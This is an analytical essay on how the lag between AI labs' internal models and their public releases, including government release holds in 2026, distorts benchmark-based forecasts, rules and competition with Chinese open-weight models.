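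Governments may also have more influence than the dates show. A company might test a model for longer to avoid another order like the one in June, and the delay would look like its own choice. Since August, the administration's unpublished framework could also have caused delays that outsiders cannot see.

### Whether the gap has widened

The gap had not clearly widened, in months, by the summer of 2026. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The Olympiad model's lead lasted about four months in 2025, and Mythos Preview's lead in ordinary work lasted about three and a half. These models are very different, and the dates don't all measure the same thing.

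The capability gap has probably grown. METR's estimates suggest that models now improve 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before, so a four-month lead represents more progress than it did in 2025.

The autumn evidence also suggests a wider gap. The gap normally shrinks just after a release, when the public gets a laboratory's recent work. But Mills' sources described unreleased models as far more powerful only two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2. If the sources were right, the companies already had much better models when they launched those two.

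Anthropic's lag may now be growing as well, because the company has paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Some launches have already been delayed, according to Constantin. The lag on Anthropic's best internal model will keep growing until the company ends the pause or a rival sells something as good. Anthropic has also postponed its next training run, which should limit how far ahead its internal models get. No government ordered the pause or the postponement.

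### What companies could disclose

Outsiders could measure the gap if each leading company published the date most staff could first use its best internal model and that model's scores on tests also given to public models. METR's chart shows that companies can do this without revealing how they train their models. The companies would need to use the same tests, because an index that only Anthropic calculates can't show whether OpenAI is ahead. They would also need to state which abilities the public versions block. Otherwise, it would wrongly appear that Fable 5 had closed the gap in hacking.

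The most useful facts about a result like the Riemann proof would be how much computing power the model used, how many other problems it failed to solve and how much a person helped. Another mathematician could then give a public model the same amount of computing power on a new problem.

Such figures are of little use if a company can leave out its strongest model. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm that no model is missing, and the risk assessments that Amodei wants at the start of each internal deployment would record when the company began using each model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, goes further and proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then test those models themselves instead of relying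 on the company's scores.

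## What a longer release lag does to measured progress

Forecasters and officials judge the speed of AI progress mostly from the test scores of publicly available models. When companies or governments hold models back for longer, progress can look slower than it is, then appear to jump when the models are released. The restrictions of June and July 2026 were too short to have this effect, but holding back every leading model for about three months probably would.

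### How outsiders score and date models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats benchmarks like exams of different difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should achieve a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, the expected score rises from 48% for a model at 145 on the index to 72% for one at 150. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from every result it has.

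The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates, and a model needs only four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score. A model in limited release or internal use can therefore have a score if somebody tests it and publishes the results. An older dataset from Epoch AI includes scores for PaLM and Chinchilla, two language models from 2022 that it lists as unreleased.

Outsiders usually depend on the developer for such results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers may report only their best scores, and that the group reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Neither method is possible for a model that only its developer can use.

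Epoch AI fits its trend line only to models that had the best score when they came out, and dates each one by its release. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so Epoch AI counts it from April. A trend rising 14 points a year gains about 4.5 points in those 117 days. Epoch AI also used the launch date for GPT-5.5, which it had tested before launch.

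METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It can test an unreleased model if the developer gives it access, and its public chart plots models by release date. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, twice as fast as before then. A model released 3.5 months late would therefore have half the horizon that the trend predicts for its release date.

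Single results are noisy, however. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared far ahead of the trend at a 50% success rate but was roughly on it at 80%. A commenter on the post reported that some METR staff thought measurement noise had inflated the 50% figure.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the day it launched the model, so the model must have been tested before the public had access. The index mainly ranks agents, but anyone who plots its results over time has to choose between the test date and the release date.

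A public score can be too low even after release. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's safeguards refused a task, testers had to either send it to the older Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. No independent tester could evaluate Mythos 5, because it was not public.

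### An example with six models

Suppose a lab finishes a new model every two months, and each scores two points higher than the last. Customers normally get a model two months after staff do. Officials then hold model C for an extra three months and every later model until month 12.

| Model | Score | Staff start using it | Normal release | Release with the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 2 |
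| B | 102 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| C | 104 | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| D | 106 | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| E | 108 | Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| F | 110 | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 12 |

The best public score stays at 102 for five months, rises to 104, and then jumps to 110. Progress inside the laboratory is a steady 12 points a year.

In month 11, a forecaster who fits a line to the public models' scores can use only models A, B and C. The line rises by 6.5 points a year and gives an estimate of about 105 for the best model, although staff are already using one that scores 110. Without the hold, the same method would have given 109.

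After month 12, the forecaster could instead overestimate progress by looking only at C and F. The public record rises by six points in the three months between them, or 24 points a year, which is twice the true rate. A line through all four public records (A, B, C and F) rises by 10.7 points a year, much closer to the true rate of 12.

A complete stop in releases would distort a trend line like Epoch AI's less. Because the line uses only models that set a record, months without one add no data, and the slope stays the same. If officials had held C until month 12 as well, a line through A and B would have kept rising at 12 points a year. The forecaster would have seen the public record fall below the line and had to work out why.

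### The ECI in 2026

The next table compares 2026 scores with the trend. Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September for all models except the last two. It fitted the trend line to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Trend values after 9 June are extrapolations.

| Model | Public release (2026) | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 |
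| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | 166, later 169 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 |

#### The summer restrictions

The restrictions of June and July had no direct effect on this trend line. Fable 5 had already launched when the Commerce Department acted, so Epoch AI recorded its release date as 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol came out 13 days late, but it would not have set a record on 26 June either, because it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been on sale since April.

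Even if officials had stopped Fable 5 before its launch and allowed it on 1 July, the measured rate of progress would have barely changed. Refitting the line to the 13 records with that later date lowers the rate from 14.2 points a year to 14.0.

The index also did not reflect the withdrawal of Fable 5, which remained the record holder from 12 June to 1 July, when no customer could use it. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model on sale during that period, scored 0.8 points lower. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so this difference could easily be noise.

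Progress plateaued in the summer. No model beat Fable 5 between 9 June and at least 13 August, while the trend rose by 2.5 points. But 65 days is not much longer than the average of 53 days between records since September 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that o1 led for a little over three months and GPT-4 for about a year.

The restrictions could have delayed later models indirectly, for example by taking up researchers' time. A delay of a few weeks would be almost impossible to see. In July, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record extended about three points below the trend, or roughly 11 weeks of progress. A hold would probably have to lengthen every leading developer's release lag by about that much before the public record looked clearly too low.

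#### Mythos Preview

Epoch AI scored Mythos Preview on hacking, but its September data include no general ECI score for the model. Epoch does not seem to have explained why.

The effect of leaving out Mythos Preview depends on how good it was. Suppose it matched Fable 5's score, though its true score was probably a little lower. That score was half a point above the trend on the day Fable 5 went on sale. It would have been three points above on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 4.6 points above on 24 February, when staff first used the model. The same capability could therefore look close to the trend or about four months ahead of it, depending on which date the analyst used.

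#### The jump to 174

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Astra had come out about nine weeks earlier, and the old trend implied a gain of about 2.5 points in that time. The new score was six points above the trend, at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for a record on that date.

Part of this difference may come from changes to the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model's score as 166, not 169, when it was new. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. If the refit raised all the top models' scores by three points, Fable 5.2 was only about three points above the September trend.

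The rest of the jump could mean that the laboratories were improving their models faster, as METR found at Anthropic, or that they were releasing progress made in earlier months. Both companies had unreleased models in late September and released much stronger ones in November. Voluntary delays like these affect public scores the same way a government hold does. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without knowing when staff first used the new models.

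### What this means for forecasts

A forecast of internal capabilities based on public scores will be late by the length of the release lag. It will also underestimate the rate of progress while the lag is growing, as the lag formula implies.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project faced a related problem when they estimated how quickly AI was speeding up programmers' work. According to surveys of Anthropic's staff, the speed-up grew from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, by which point the staff had Mythos Preview. The forecasters subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help from AI counts as zero. The result rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

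They thought this was too fast because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. They therefore calculated the doubling time as if the model had arrived about five and a half months later, when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months.

The choice of date has a large effect on the forecast. One of the forecasters estimated the current speed-up at 2 times, and expected that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI once the speed-up reached 20 times. Getting from 2 to 20 takes about 4.25 doublings, which is less than nine months with the uncorrected doubling time and about 15 months with the corrected one. The forecaster finally used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues, which gives 21 months.

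The correction is reasonable if Mythos Preview was a lucky jump. But METR later found a sustained acceleration on the same internal index. Some of what the forecasters removed may therefore have been real acceleration, in which case the best figure is between 2 and 3.5 months.

Anthropic's published internal scores made the correction possible. A forecaster using only the public ECI would have had no data point for Mythos Preview in April and would have seen nothing unusual when Fable 5 appeared close to the trend in June.

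### Rules that depend on public scores

If a government ties a rule to public benchmark scores, its own release limits could mislead it and delay the rule. Suppose a law in the six-model example required stronger security once the best public model scored 108. Staff would have such a model in month 8. The public score would normally reach 108 in month 10, but the hold would delay that to month 12. A longer hold would delay the security requirement further.

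Executive Order 14409 mostly avoids this problem because it relies on the government's own tests rather than public scores. The August framework is harder to judge because it reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models without defining the term. If officials compare new models with the best public one, weaker models would qualify for review during a plateau.

Revisions to an index also cause problems for a law that relies on its scores. A law with a threshold of 168 would not have covered GPT-6 Astra on the figures Lee gave but would have covered it in November, even though the model may not have changed. A general score can also hide the ability that worries officials. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

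A record score doesn't show that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A government that wanted to regulate AI able to replace researchers would need to test models on researchers' work.

### System cards, official tests and internal scores

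Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that outsiders can still learn about unreleased models. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview without selling the model, and METR and Epoch AI tested it before its release, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes on the system card. Government testers in Britain and the United States have examined unreleased models too.

This reply is good for models in limited release but much weaker for models that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Officials can also keep their results secret, in which case the results help them make decisions but don't improve public forecasts.

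The published scores can also be hard to use. Anthropic has included its internal ECI in system cards since Mythos Preview, but only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the plot. Anthropic's index also relies mostly on private benchmarks that few outside models have been tested on, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

If companies reported when staff first used each model and how it scored on at least four hard enough benchmarks from the public index, Epoch AI could plot each model twice, by date of first internal use and by date of public release. In the six-model example, the internal-use line would rise steadily by 12 points a year while the public-release line flattened and then jumped, and readers could see that the hold caused the difference.

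Companies may not want rivals to see such figures immediately. If they added the date and the benchmark results to the confidential summaries they already send to California, the state could track internal capabilities without publishing the figures. Forecasters would still have to wait for the public release, but a rule based on capability could take effect before then.

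## How competition changes the gap

Competition between AI companies can shorten the internal–public gap or lengthen it. A company has a reason to release a new model quickly if it fears losing customers, and to keep the model internal if it fears that rivals will learn from it. In 2026 the fear of losing customers was usually stronger. A government hold on releases by every leading American company would weaken that fear, and if the hold lasted more than a few months, the best publicly available model might be a Chinese open-weight one.

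### Reasons to release early

According to the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), frontier developers recover a significant part of their training costs in the first few months of general sale, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If this profitable period lasts four months and rivals keep to their schedules, a 13-day hold on release takes up about a tenth of it.

Cheap open-weight models add to the competitive pressure. The newsletter Interconnects argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need a meaningful performance lead to keep growing revenue, because many customers would switch to a far cheaper open model. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for that model as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5.

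Releasing a model also brings in user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on that feedback.

The American companies behaved as if speed mattered. In September and October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released strong new models and took turns in the lead, even while calling for the industry to slow down, as *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, from the Chinese column DoNews, pointed out.

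### Reasons to keep a model

Stix and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI companies might soon start holding models back instead of rushing to release them. They argued that if the first company to build human-level AI takes the whole market, it makes sense for companies to "throttle competitors' access" to their best systems and stop telling rivals how far they have got. They mentioned Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent AI, so it has no customers to lose by keeping its earlier models private.

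The more a model speeds up research, the more a laboratory helps its rivals by releasing it. Suppose a laboratory is four months ahead, and its newest model makes research 10% faster than its rivals' own models do. If it sells the model at once, the rivals work 10% faster for those four months and gain about 12 days. That is a small loss in return for several months of sales. If the model doubled the speed of research, the rivals would gain four months, the laboratory's whole lead.

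Companies are likely to keep releasing models as long as their rivals have tools nearly as good and sales pay for research. Withholding a model becomes attractive to a company that can go without those sales for a while and whose model does much of the research itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but this does not show that withholding had become attractive to the company, because its main rivals have research agents of their own.

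A company can also sell a model but block the help with AI research that rivals want most, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If other companies do the same, competition will keep the gap small for everyday work but not for AI research.

### A hold on every leading American company

When officials restrict all the leading American companies for the same length of time, none of them loses customers to another by waiting. The profitable period that Ball describes starts later but also ends later, because the rival models that would end it are also delayed. A shared delay therefore removes much of the pressure to release new models, while the companies' reasons to use them internally stay the same. The companies would find it legally difficult to agree on such a delay themselves.

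Companies would continue to compete in some ways. If officials reviewed every model for a fixed 30 days, the company that submitted first would still launch first, so each would hurry to finish its model. Companies could also cut prices or sell models they expected to fall just below the review threshold.

Developers not covered by the rule would keep releasing models as before. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could let Chinese rivals win at developing models and selling them abroad. Foreign customers would have the most reason to switch if officials again restricted access by nationality, as they did in June.

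### Developers outside the leading laboratories

To distil a competitor's model, a developer needs the model's answers but not its weights. Holding back a release therefore stops competitors from distilling the newest model, unless someone with early access helps them, but they can still distil older models that are on the market.

A hold deprives academic researchers and start-ups of a research tool that the laboratories' own staff can still use. If each new model makes research 10% faster, a hold that keeps outsiders one more model behind sets them back roughly a month of progress in a year. Smaller developers may also get less warning of a hold, since the White House largely left them out of its framework briefings, as Stan reported.

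When a government holds back a model, competing models from companies outside the hold also look better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October with a score of 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53. By early December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in November, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If officials had held back those releases, Moonshot would have stayed close to the top for longer.

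A short hold probably helps these developers, because they can win customers immediately and lose little research. During a long hold, they might sell more while falling further behind the laboratories' internal models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first closed model on sale to reach the same score.

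| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. The French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web, but it did not displace Kimi.

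Kimi K3.1 Pro looks less impressive in real use. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in users' own sessions, such as whether users complain or confirm that a task is finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models there but only 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Even a compressed copy of the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so hardly anyone can run it on a home computer.

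Estimates of the average lag vary with the method. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When it excluded near-ties by requiring a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap of 8 ECI points fits the longer figure better, since it represents almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

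A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The lag may be longer on private tests because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public ones. Some testers also run open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the models' scores, so the private figure may be somewhat too high.

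### When an open-weight model would lead

Suppose officials delay every leading American release by *D* months, while open-weight developers keep their pace. If open-weight models normally trail the closed models on sale by *k* months, they now trail by

*k* − *D*.

They lead when *D* is greater than *k*. The table applies this to the different estimates of the lag.

| Estimate of the open-weight lag | No hold | 1-month hold | 3-month hold | 6-month hold |
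|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 2 months behind | 1 behind | 1 ahead | 4 ahead |
| Epoch AI, counting near-ties | 4 behind | 3 behind | 1 behind | 2 ahead |
| Epoch AI, higher score required | 6 behind | 5 behind | 3 behind | Level |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 behind | 7–9 behind | 5–7 behind | 2–4 behind |

A one-month hold would not make an open-weight model the best public model on any of these estimates. A three-month hold could do so briefly, just after a strong open-weight release. Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, came out on 1 September. If officials had delayed it and every later American model by 90 days, it would have come out on 30 November, and Kimi would have been the best public model for the 26 days after Moonshot published its weights. With a 180-day hold, Kimi would have led for 116 days, unless a better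 open-weight model replaced it sooner.

The same method can estimate when open-weight models would catch up during a future hold. If officials had begun on 3 December to delay every new American model by six months, Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, would have remained about the best closed model on sale until June. If open-weight developers were four months behind, they would match it around 9 March and then stay ahead for as long as the delays continued. If they were six months behind, they would match it around 9 May and then stay roughly level. On the private benchmarks, they would not catch up until July at the earliest, by which time newer American models would be on sale.

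Open-weight competition also limits how far a hold can widen the internal–public gap. The release lag ends when any company offers an equally good model, so the hold lengthens it by

min(*D*, *k*).

If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, a six-month hold on releases adds only four months to the public's delay. At 14 ECI points a year, the public frontier would be 4.7 points lower than without the hold, rather than 7 points lower. Customers would get the stronger model from a different company, while the American laboratories would remain as far ahead internally as before.

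Hacking figures matter most here because the American limits mainly concern hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) relayed an American developer's finding that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had announced that model. The committees concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

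Broader tests show a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on a combined scale of hacking ability in October. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Withholding a model because of its hacking ability would therefore do little to keep that ability from attackers after about half a year.

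### If open-weight developers depend on distillation

The calculation changes if open-weight developers make progress mainly by copying the closed models on sale. If they are four months behind when a six-month hold begins, they can keep distilling the better American models already on sale and catch up at the end of the fourth month. They then have no better model to copy for the last two months of the hold.

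A developer that depended entirely on distillation would then stop progressing, and the best open-weight model would match the best closed one but never pass it. If the developer could progress at half speed on its own, it would be one month ahead at the end of the hold instead of two.

Officials or companies could also cut off distillation from the start by withdrawing existing models or blocking suspicious accounts. The open-weight developer would then progress at half speed for the full six-month hold, making up three months of its four-month lag and remaining one month behind.

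Distillation probably matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so much less computing power would struggle to stay within a few months of the frontier through their own experiments alone, though published research and talented staff also help.

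On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six leading Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). House committees reported that developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

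It is unclear how much Chinese developers would slow down without distillation. DoNews reports that Chinese models had about two quiet months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and some people took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the open-weight gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3.

That recovery is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of further reinforcement learning, so it may have inherited whatever K3 had learned from American models. On the other hand, two months without a major release is not unusual. Partial dependence seems most likely, which would make a lasting open-weight lead possible after a six-month hold but unlikely after a three-month one.

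### American companies that use Chinese models

Many American businesses already choose Chinese models, even without a government hold on American releases. The House committees attributed this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, in findings their Republican chairmen published on 20 November. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models there in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so these figures probably exaggerate the shift in the wider market.

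The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

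The committees opened their investigation in April, so the summer's restrictions can't have caused these habits. A long hold could still strengthen them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, although it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Some customers who switched during a hold would therefore stay with the Chinese model after the hold ended.

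American developers have had little to offer these customers. In the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative eleven days after the committees' findings. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

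### The prediction of catch-up and bans

The technology writer Ramez Naam and the commentator Andrew Curran predicted that delays to American releases would let Chinese models close the gap, and that the United States would respond by banning those models.

The evidence that the American holds helped China catch up is mixed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, soon after the holds, and lawmakers took it as a sign that China was catching up. But K3 was 95 days behind the frontier, matching a closed model from the spring, before either hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer to the frontier in October, when no government hold was publicly known. The holds lasted 13 and 19 days, which is too short to explain either release.

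However, the gap reopened in November because American companies released better models. A hold of several months would have prevented that, so the reasoning behind the prediction is sound, even though nothing that happened over the summer tested it.

The prediction also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. The House committees mentioned reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China withheld its strongest models too, a long American hold would slow the public frontier much more.

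After Kimi K3 came out, the White House and Congress discussed proposals to ban or severely limit Chinese open-weight models, and Silicon Valley mostly objected, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that in November the House chairmen recommended the narrower step of keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. They also proposed a national effort to build American open-weight models. Under their recommendations, private companies such as Airbnb could keep using Qwen.

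The chairmen cited security, dependence on China and the alleged copying of American models, not a lead that China had gained from release delays. Naam and Curran were therefore right that strong Chinese models would lead to calls for restrictions, but no general ban had followed by late November.

If the United States combined a ban with a long hold, its customers would lose the most. With a six-month hold and a four-month open-weight lag, people abroad could use models four months behind where American releases would have been without the hold, while Americans who obeyed the ban would be six months behind.
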